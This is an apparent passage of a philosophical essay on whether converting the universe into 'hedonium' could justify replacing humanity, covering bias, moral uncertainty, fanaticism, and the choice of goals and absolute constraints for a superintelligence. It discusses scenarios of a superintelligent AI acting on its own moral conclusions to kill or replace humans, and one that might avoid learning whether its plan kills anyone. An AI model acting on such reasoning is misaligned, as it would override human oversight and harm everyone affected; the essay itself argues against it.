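For example, the principle that if one event caused another, the second wouldn't have happened without the first seems obvious until we consider Huemer's case of two assassins, Lefty and Righty, who fire at the same man. Lefty's bullet arrives first and kills him, but if Lefty hadn't fired, Righty's bullet would have killed him. So Lefty caused the death, even though it would have happened without him.

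"Pleasure is what makes life good" may have the same fault. When people consider this principle, they probably think of a child laughing or a good meal with friends, which involve much more than pleasure. They would overlook cases such as a reward circuit that feels bliss in an empty galaxy. The abstract intuitions Huemer favours most are purely formal, such as transitivity. Hedonism isn't one of them, because it is a claim about which things are good.

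A long argument can also easily leave readers who find each step plausible much more confident than they should be, because small doubts about the premises add up. The hedonium argument has six premises. Someone who is 90% sure of each, and thinks they are independent, should be only about 53% sure that all six are true. At 80% each, the figure falls to 26%. These figures aren't estimates of the chance that replacing humanity would be right, because the conclusion could still be true if a premise is false.

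People may also take pride in accepting a conclusion that frightens everyone else. Philosophers call this "biting the bullet", which makes it sound brave, and a student who does it in a seminar may seem more rigorous than one who says the argument must have gone wrong somewhere. Selection could have a similar effect without any pride. Kahane mentions Tim Mulgan's point that philosophers' agreement about the experience machine is suspicious, since many undergraduates aren't convinced by it and few of those become philosophers. Selection may have worked in the opposite direction among total hedonistic utilitarians. People who find hedonium unbearable tend to give up the theory, so its remaining defenders are disproportionately people who aren't disturbed by hedonium.

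Misanthropy is a cruder bias. Someone who is disgusted by war and factory farming might welcome an argument for human extinction and check it less carefully than an argument against it. He could test himself by asking whether he would be equally willing to replace whales with hedonium. If the argument persuades him about humans but not about whales, he is probably responding to what he dislikes about humans. Money can similarly bias someone, such as an investor in a company that hopes to build humanity's successors.

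The evidence for these biases is weaker than the evidence that people favour humans over animals or neglect large numbers, and it would be unfair to assume that any particular defender of hedonium has them. But as before, if a certain kind of person would find the argument convincing whether or not its conclusion was true, their being convinced is no evidence that the conclusion is true.

Discussion might expose some of these biases. Director's *Intuitions, Biases, and Extra-Wide Reflective Equilibrium* recommends that philosophers test their intuitions in large groups whose members have different backgrounds, opinions and methods. One reason is a theorem about juries. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, that falls to about 2%. A diverse group might notice one member's misanthropy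 or excessive fondness for neat theories, but it would be much less use against a bias towards human survival, because all its members would be human.

### Past blindness and past atrocities

History gives people a reason to doubt their moral intuitions even when they can't identify a bias. In *On the overwhelming importance of shaping the far future*, Beckstead (2013) cites a long record of societies accepting absurd practices, psychological research on bias, and deep inconsistencies in ordinary moral beliefs. Beckstead concludes that people should trust their intuitions less, especially those that fit the pattern of a known bias, and shouldn't dismiss a moral theory because of a few unpleasant examples. If Beckstead is right, the hedonium example alone isn't enough to refute total hedonistic utilitarianism.

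Evan Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that our society is probably doing something terrible without knowing it. Almost every earlier society did, so it would be odd if ours were the first to get everything right. The Romans, for example, prided themselves on abolishing human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people.

His other argument is that there are many ways to go wrong. Suppose we consider 15 independent practices, such as how we treat prisoners, the poor or unborn children, and are 95% sure that each one isn't a catastrophe. The chance that we are right about all 15 is only about 46%. Some of the possible mistakes are enormous. If a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a human, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, then killing a hundred million pigs a year in the United States is as bad as killing a million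 people a year.

These arguments make it more credible that people are wrong about minds unlike their own. Many past catastrophes involved treating someone's interests as if they counted for little, and a future society might think we did the same to artificial minds. But the chance that we are making *some* large mistake is much higher than the chance that we are making this one. Williams points out that many possible mistakes are opposites. We may punish criminals too harshly or too leniently, and we may value humanity too highly or not highly enough. Replacing humanity would also create new victims, whereas ending slavery stopped harm to people who already existed.

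Williams's examples also include people who did terrible things because they thought they were doing good. Crusaders and inquisitors killed and tortured in the name of a God they called just. Soldiers of empire were proud of spreading civilisation. Williams supposes that even some Nazis sincerely believed they were improving the human condition in the long run. He uses these cases to show how blind people can be, but they also show that people's conviction that mass killing serves a greater good is very poor evidence that it does.

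A version of the earlier calculation shows why. Suppose that only one in every 1,000 proposals for mass killing would make the world better, and that thoughtful people endorse 90% of the good proposals and 5% of the bad ones, which is generous to them. They would then endorse about 55 bad proposals for every good one, so a proposal they endorsed would have under a 2% chance of being good.

A utilitarian can reply that hedonium belongs in a different category, because the crusaders had false beliefs about God and gave little weight to their victims' suffering, whereas every human's pleasure and pain counts in full in the argument for hedonium. This difference does make one in 1,000 a less reliable starting figure. But the crusaders also thought that their cause was unlike the others. The argument for hedonium depends on factual premises about which minds can feel and how much, and if those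 are wrong, everyone could die without the gain in pleasure that was meant to justify it.

The record of atrocities mainly concerns killing, so it is much weaker evidence about which outcome would be better. It hardly counts against a peaceful handover in which people freely choose to have no children.

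## What should people do if the hypothesis might be true?

Someone who thinks that creating hedonium would probably be a terrible crime, but isn't certain, faces moral uncertainty. This means they have to act without being sure which moral theory is correct.

The most influential method for this problem is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, or more loosely, expected moral value. To use it, the woman scores each act by how strongly each moral theory favours or opposes it, multiplies each score by her credence in the theory (how likely she thinks it is to be correct) and adds up the results. She then chooses the act with the highest total. An insurer that doesn't know which houses will burn does a similar calculation when it multiplies the cost of each possible fire by its probability.

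Suppose she can either convert the universe into hedonium or leave everything alone. Leaving everything alone scores 0 on every theory. She has 10% credence in total hedonistic utilitarianism and 90% in a theory that forbids mass killing. The scores for conversion are invented.

| Theory | Credence | Score | Credence × score | Rescaled score | Credence × rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
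| Total hedonistic utilitarianism | 10% | +20,000 | +2,000 | +1 | +0.1 |
| A theory that forbids mass killing | 90% | −1,000 | −900 | −1 | −0.9 |
| Total | | | +1,100 | | −0.8 |

With the original scores, she should convert the universe, even though she thinks it 90% likely that this would be very wrong. She should still do it if her credence in hedonism fell to 5%. The last two columns shrink each theory's scores to the same range, from −1 to 1. With these scores, she should leave humanity alone, even though her beliefs about which theory is correct haven't changed.

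### Comparing theories

Neither scale is obviously right. The +20,000 might stand for units of pleasure, but a rule against killing gives no way to convert killings into those units. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018) defends the method only for cases where people can measure and compare every theory's scores. So someone can accept the method but deny that it applies to hedonium.

Rescaling can give trivial preferences too much weight. Suppose the woman's only decision is whether to give a stranger a biscuit. Hedonism slightly favours this, but rescaling stretches that slight preference to 1, giving it as much weight as a preference about the whole universe. She could instead fix one scale for every choice she might ever face, but then hedonism would have almost no influence on her ordinary decisions, because their stakes are trivial compared with hedonium. MacAskill, Bykvist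 and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, discuss a related method called variance voting, which equalises how much each theory's scores vary rather than their highest and lowest values. The result still depends on which options she includes.

Even if the theories are comparable, one with enormous stakes can determine a decision when hardly anyone believes it. Philosophers call this fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that has time to help in only one of two rooms. One room contains a person who will certainly die without help. The other has four residents, but there is only a 50% chance they are at home. The robot has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory that slightly favours helping the four, and 1% credence in a theory with a very strong duty to save anyone in immediate danger.

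| | Utilitarian score (99%) | Duty-based score (1%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help where four people may be | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Help the visible person | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot helps the visible person, so its choice follows the 1% theory rather than the 99% theory. Fanaticism can therefore protect humans as well as threaten them. If the woman adds 1% credence in a theory on which mass killing has a value of −1,000,000, this outweighs hedonism's +2,000 five times over. But a hedonist could answer with a still larger number, and it is hard to see why the theory with the biggest numbers should determine the choice.

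### Other ways to handle moral uncertainty

The simplest alternative is to act on whichever theory seems most likely. This can go badly wrong when similar theories split the probability between them. If the woman divides her other 90% equally among ten theories that all forbid mass killing, each gets 9%. Hedonism, at 10%, is then the most likely theory, so under this rule she should convert the universe.

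Szabo and colleagues suggest judging each option by its median score, weighted by credence. Conversion's median is −1,000, however high a score hedonism gives it, and they prove that the method is never fanatical. But it avoids fanaticism by ignoring the size of the stakes. If she had 51% credence that conversion was slightly good and 49% that it was the worst crime in history, the method would favour conversion.

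Their other proposal, a trimmed mean, discards a fixed share of credence at each extreme and averages the rest. Discarding 5% at each end lowers the total for conversion from +1,100 to about +167. Discarding 6% makes it negative, so humanity's survival would depend on which percentage is used, and nobody has a good reason to choose one over another.

In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins proposes that people score an act by how much they desire it, supposing a theory is true, instead of by the value the theory assigns to it. This could reduce hedonism's influence on the decision, since many people wouldn't want hedonium 20,000 times as much as a biscuit even if they believed the theory. But it also lets a selfish person give morality a low score because he doesn't much care about it.

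In a moral parliament, theories get delegates in proportion to people's credence in them. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes an automated version, in which a machine simulates the delegates' negotiations and votes and follows the result. In the woman's parliament, 10 of the 100 delegates would be hedonists. They would lose a simple vote on conversion, but they could trade their votes on every other issue for some distant galaxies. The outcome would depend heavily on the rules, because a 51% majority that never needed anyone else's votes could ignore the hedonists.

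All these methods help one person decide what to do, but conversion would kill other people who never agreed to the calculation. In *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, van de Poel rejects maximising expected choiceworthiness for decisions about imposing risks on others, partly because the method can't be justified well enough. This seems right for hedonium, because people would have good grounds to object to being killed for a theory that their killer thinks is 90% likely to be false.

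### Three goals for a superintelligence

Whoever chose the goals of a superintelligent machine might have to settle this question for everyone. The most ambitious of three options Bostrom compared is to tell the machine to do what is morally right, since it might answer moral questions that humans have failed to answer. If the machine found no suitable moral truths, it could follow humanity's extrapolated wishes or shut itself down, as a 2020 summary of *Superintelligence* explains.

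The milder option is to do what humanity would want, but only among morally permissible acts. The remaining option drops the moral condition and follows what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. This is Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition. The options lead to different results depending on which moral view is correct:

| Goal | If total hedonistic utilitarianism is true | If morality only forbids acts such as killing | If there are no moral truths |
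|---|---|---|---|
| Do what is right | Convert everything, including humans | Avoid those acts, with little guidance about the rest | Use the fallback |
| Do what humanity would want among permissible acts | Convert everything, since nothing else is permissible | Follow humanity's wishes within those limits | Follow humanity's wishes, since nothing is forbidden |
| Follow humanity's extrapolated wishes | Spare humans, unless they would choose hedonium | Follow those wishes, even if they break a moral rule | Follow those wishes |

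If total hedonistic utilitarianism is true, following humanity's wishes protects humans best but could be worst for everyone else. If people still didn't care about digital minds after reflection, the machine might let them mistreat billions of such minds. The options differ much less on Yudkowsky's account of morality, because what is right depends on what people would want after reflection. Arbital separates that account from the proposal about what to build, so someone can reject the account and still think the proposal is the safest available.

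### Keeping one galaxy

Bostrom acknowledged that anyone who prefers his compromise of sparing only the Milky Way doesn't always put moral permissibility first. Haggstrom thought the loss was immense, however small a fraction of the total it was. He compared Bostrom's defence to justifying a murder by pointing out that more than 7 billion other people are still alive.

Haggstrom is right if total hedonistic utilitarianism is certainly true, but Bostrom has a better defence if it is only possibly true. In the example, leaving humanity one galaxy in a hundred billion lowers hedonism's score by 0.0000002 and raises the other theory's score from −1,000 to 0, provided that hedonium in empty galaxies isn't bad under that theory. Compared with converting everything, this raises the expected score from 1,100 to almost 2,000, or from −0.8 to almost 0.1 with the rescaled scores.

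This defence still needs a comparison between theories. Since 1,000 is a twentieth of 20,000, the example assumes that killing humanity is as bad as losing five billion galaxies of hedonium. If it were only as bad as losing a tenth of a galaxy, converting everything would have the highest score. With Haggstrom's figure of 10⁴⁵ happy beings in the Milky Way, a tenth of a galaxy is 10⁴⁴ of them. Most people who think mass killing is wrong would deny that any number of happy beings could make it right, but that also means rejecting the method of adding up scores.

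### Would a wiser machine be good for humans?

Some people hope that nobody will need to choose a machine's goals carefully, because a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and do it. Hendrycks points out that this hope requires three premises:

1. Moral claims can be true or false, and reason can discover which are true.
2. The true ones are good for humans if AIs apply them.
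3. AIs that know about morality will base their decisions on it and not on something else.

Hendrycks thinks it would be foolish to bet humanity's future on all three being true. If each has a 70% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is about 34%.

If the right action is very harmful to humans, the second premise is false. Hendrycks argues for doubting that premise by considering several moral theories. A utilitarian machine might replace humans, as in Bostrom's example. A machine that followed Kant would refuse to kill or lie to people, but it might not care whether they had good lives in a world increasingly built for machines. Rawls asked what society people would choose if they didn't know their place in it, and a society chosen this way might protect humans as its worst-off members. But the machines could leave humans out of the agreement,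 much as people who imagine Rawls's choice rarely consider that they might be cows. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people choosing in this way would maximise average well-being, which could again favour replacing humans.

The third premise is also doubtful. Müller and Cannon argued in 2021 that a superintelligence would reason about ethics far better than humans do, and would therefore realise that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong and change its goal. Haggstrom (2021) replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the machine would need some standard for deciding whether to change its goal. If its goal is to make paperclips, it will choose whichever option leads to more paperclips, which will usually be to keep the goal. It could understand that killing everyone breaks the Ten Commandments and still not care,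 just as an atheist can know that the Sabbath rules forbid work and go to work anyway.

Haggstrom allows for exceptions. A more powerful machine might offer to build a mountain of paperclips if the first machine adopts a different goal, and threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds if the first machine refuses. More importantly, the machine would act on moral truth if three claims were all correct: a moral truth exists, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it, and knowing it compels the agent to act on it. He calls this the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but admits that his argument about paperclips is slightly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable goal whatever it learns about morality.

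If the Tall Order and total hedonistic utilitarianism are both true, building any superintelligence would doom humanity, whatever goal its designers chose. If only total hedonistic utilitarianism is true, the designers may be able to choose between what is best for humans and what is best for the universe. Bostrom's three options therefore give people a real choice only if a superintelligence wouldn't automatically act on moral truth. Making machines more moral protects humans only if acting on moral truth is good for them. If it isn't, a machine that ignored morality and obeyed its owners might be safer.

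### Absolute constraints

Designers could also forbid a machine from doing certain things, regardless of its moral conclusions. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, defends constraints that no amount of value can override. For example, a machine might be able to use the resources supporting 100 happy humans to support a million beings, each ten times happier. If it had an absolute constraint against killing, it could conclude that this outcome would be better and still refuse to kill the humans.

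Barrington argues that a machine that wants to kill millions of people has probably gone wrong. Suppose its builders think there is a 1 in 20 chance that faulty goals would make it want this, and a 1 in 100,000 chance that the killing is what they should want. If the machine then proposes the killing, faulty goals are 5,000 times as likely as the killing being what they should want. Barrington also thinks a small group of engineers has no right to create technology aimed at destroying everyone else's lives and communities. People don't let elected officials do whatever they calculate to be best, Barrington notes.

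Designers might instead try to make the machine believe that humans are worth more than any number of happier beings. Barrington objects that if this belief is false, the machine may find evidence against it. If the designers make the belief too strong for evidence to shift, it may distort the machine's other beliefs. For example, the machine might decide that humans are special because of their DNA, and replace them with creatures that have human DNA but feel nothing. A constraint avoids this problem because it doesn't require a false belief about value.

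Absolute rules are hard to apply to risky acts, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* asks how someone who thinks killing an innocent person is always wrong should treat acts with a minuscule risk of killing one. If every such risk is forbidden, nobody may drive to the supermarket. Barrington proposes multiplying the seriousness of a violation by its probability and rounding the result, so that very small expected violations count as zero. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing one person might round to zero, while the same chance of killing everyone might not.

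Barrington accepts an odd consequence of this. Suppose Ronnie points a revolver with 100 chambers and one bullet at Amber. If the bullet is in the first chamber, pulling the trigger will kill her, but not pulling it will lead to many other deaths. If the bullet is anywhere else, pulling the trigger will only frighten her. If a 1% risk of killing someone rounds to zero, Ronnie should pull the trigger, since doing so might prevent many deaths. But if he knew where the bullet was, he should not pull the trigger in either case, because he would either kill Amber or frighten her for nothing. A machine built to round risks this way could have a reason to avoid finding out whether its plan would kill someone.

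Designers would also have to word the constraint well. Barrington warns that a machine forbidden to kill might make people so miserable that they killed themselves. The same rule also wouldn't stop it from persuading everyone not to have children. Absolute constraints seem a good defence against a sudden massacre but a weaker one against gradual extinction.

### Waiting

The woman who might convert the universe could also wait until she knew more. In the example, acting now has an expected score of +1,100. If she could wait until she knew which theory was true, she would have a 10% chance of learning that hedonism was correct and gaining 20,000, and a 90% chance of learning that it wasn't and leaving humanity alone. Waiting therefore has an expected score of +2,000, minus any value lost through the delay, so it beats acting now unless the delay destroys more than 45% of hedonium's value.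 If hedonium could last a billion years, a million years of study would lose only about 0.1% of its value.

Waiting is valuable because she can convert humans later but can't bring them back. Creating a billion happy digital minds would also be hard to reverse, since deleting them might be as bad as killing people. If she wants to keep her options open, she should avoid both converting humans and creating the digital minds.

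But more time may not produce an answer. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill in Forethought's series *Better Futures*, argues that people probably won't converge on the correct moral view and act on it, even with superintelligent advisers. People may agree about morality now because they have reflected on it so little, just as two people who set off from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

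If there is a moral truth, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to strike most people as weird and even alien. People might learn it and not care. If moral beliefs do motivate them, people might avoid learning a truth that would make them act against their own interests. If there is no moral truth, people have even less reason to arrive at the same moral views. Two people could both become classical utilitarians and still disagree about which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them.

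These points reduce the value of waiting but don't remove it. Even if people never agreed about ethics, they might learn whether very simple minds can feel anything, and clearly establishing that they can't would save humanity from a disastrous mistake. But people and animals would go on suffering in the meantime, so a delay in replacing humanity shouldn't become a reason to delay everything else.

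Waiting also only works if nobody else acts first. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, another essay in the series, *Persistent Path-Dependence*, argues that people this century will be able to influence the value of the far future in predictable ways. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* finds the main argument of the series surprisingly robust but says the series often speculates too much about how the future will go. But the risk of an early, irreversible decision doesn't depend on the more speculative parts. One person who was sure about hedonium and had enough power could make that decision for everyone.

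### Compromise

If people still disagree, they could make a deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a millionaire who wants every known coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He could buy most of them with a small share of the world's wealth, because their owners would rather have his money. Similarly, most people may want a good life near Earth and care little about distant galaxies, while total utilitarians care about all galaxies equally. If most people got the Milky Way and the utilitarians got everything else, both groups would have nearly all they wanted.

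This is Bostrom's division of the universe, but Haggstrom's objection to it is much weaker when the two groups have to bargain. If hedonists control 1% of all resources, the deal raises their share to almost 100%, so a strict utilitarian should gladly accept it. The galaxy they give up would count as a loss only if the hedonists could have had it without the deal.

Two groups with different values could also create something that satisfies both groups. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that if some people care only about bliss and others mainly about wisdom, they might build a society whose members have both. This is less promising for hedonium, because making beings wise takes energy that a strict hedonist would rather use to produce more pleasure.

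Similar views can be harder to reconcile than very different ones. Two groups of hedonists who disagreed about which minds feel the most pleasure would both want every distant galaxy, and each might think the minds the other favored were worthless. They would have less to trade with each other than with people who wanted only the Milky Way. Other people might want more and more galaxies for selfish reasons, such as building shrines to themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that altruists would make up only a tenth of the people with an unlimited desire for resources.

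Bargaining also invites threats. Someone who didn't care about suffering could threaten to create vast numbers of miserable minds unless the hedonists handed over their galaxies. If suffering counts for much more than happiness, even a few threats carried out could wipe out most of the future's value. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit they haven't studied this problem in depth, and it may be the biggest weakness in their case for compromise.

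Humans would also need some way to enforce the deal. A hedonist who had promised to spare the Milky Way would have a reason to break her promise once all the other galaxies were full. MacAskill and Moorhouse think superintelligence could make contracts that nobody can break, but people would have to set these up while hedonists still needed their consent. An early deal about everything could lock in mistakes that longer reflection would have corrected. It would be safer to agree first that nobody may destroy anyone else, and decide later what to do with the distant galaxies.
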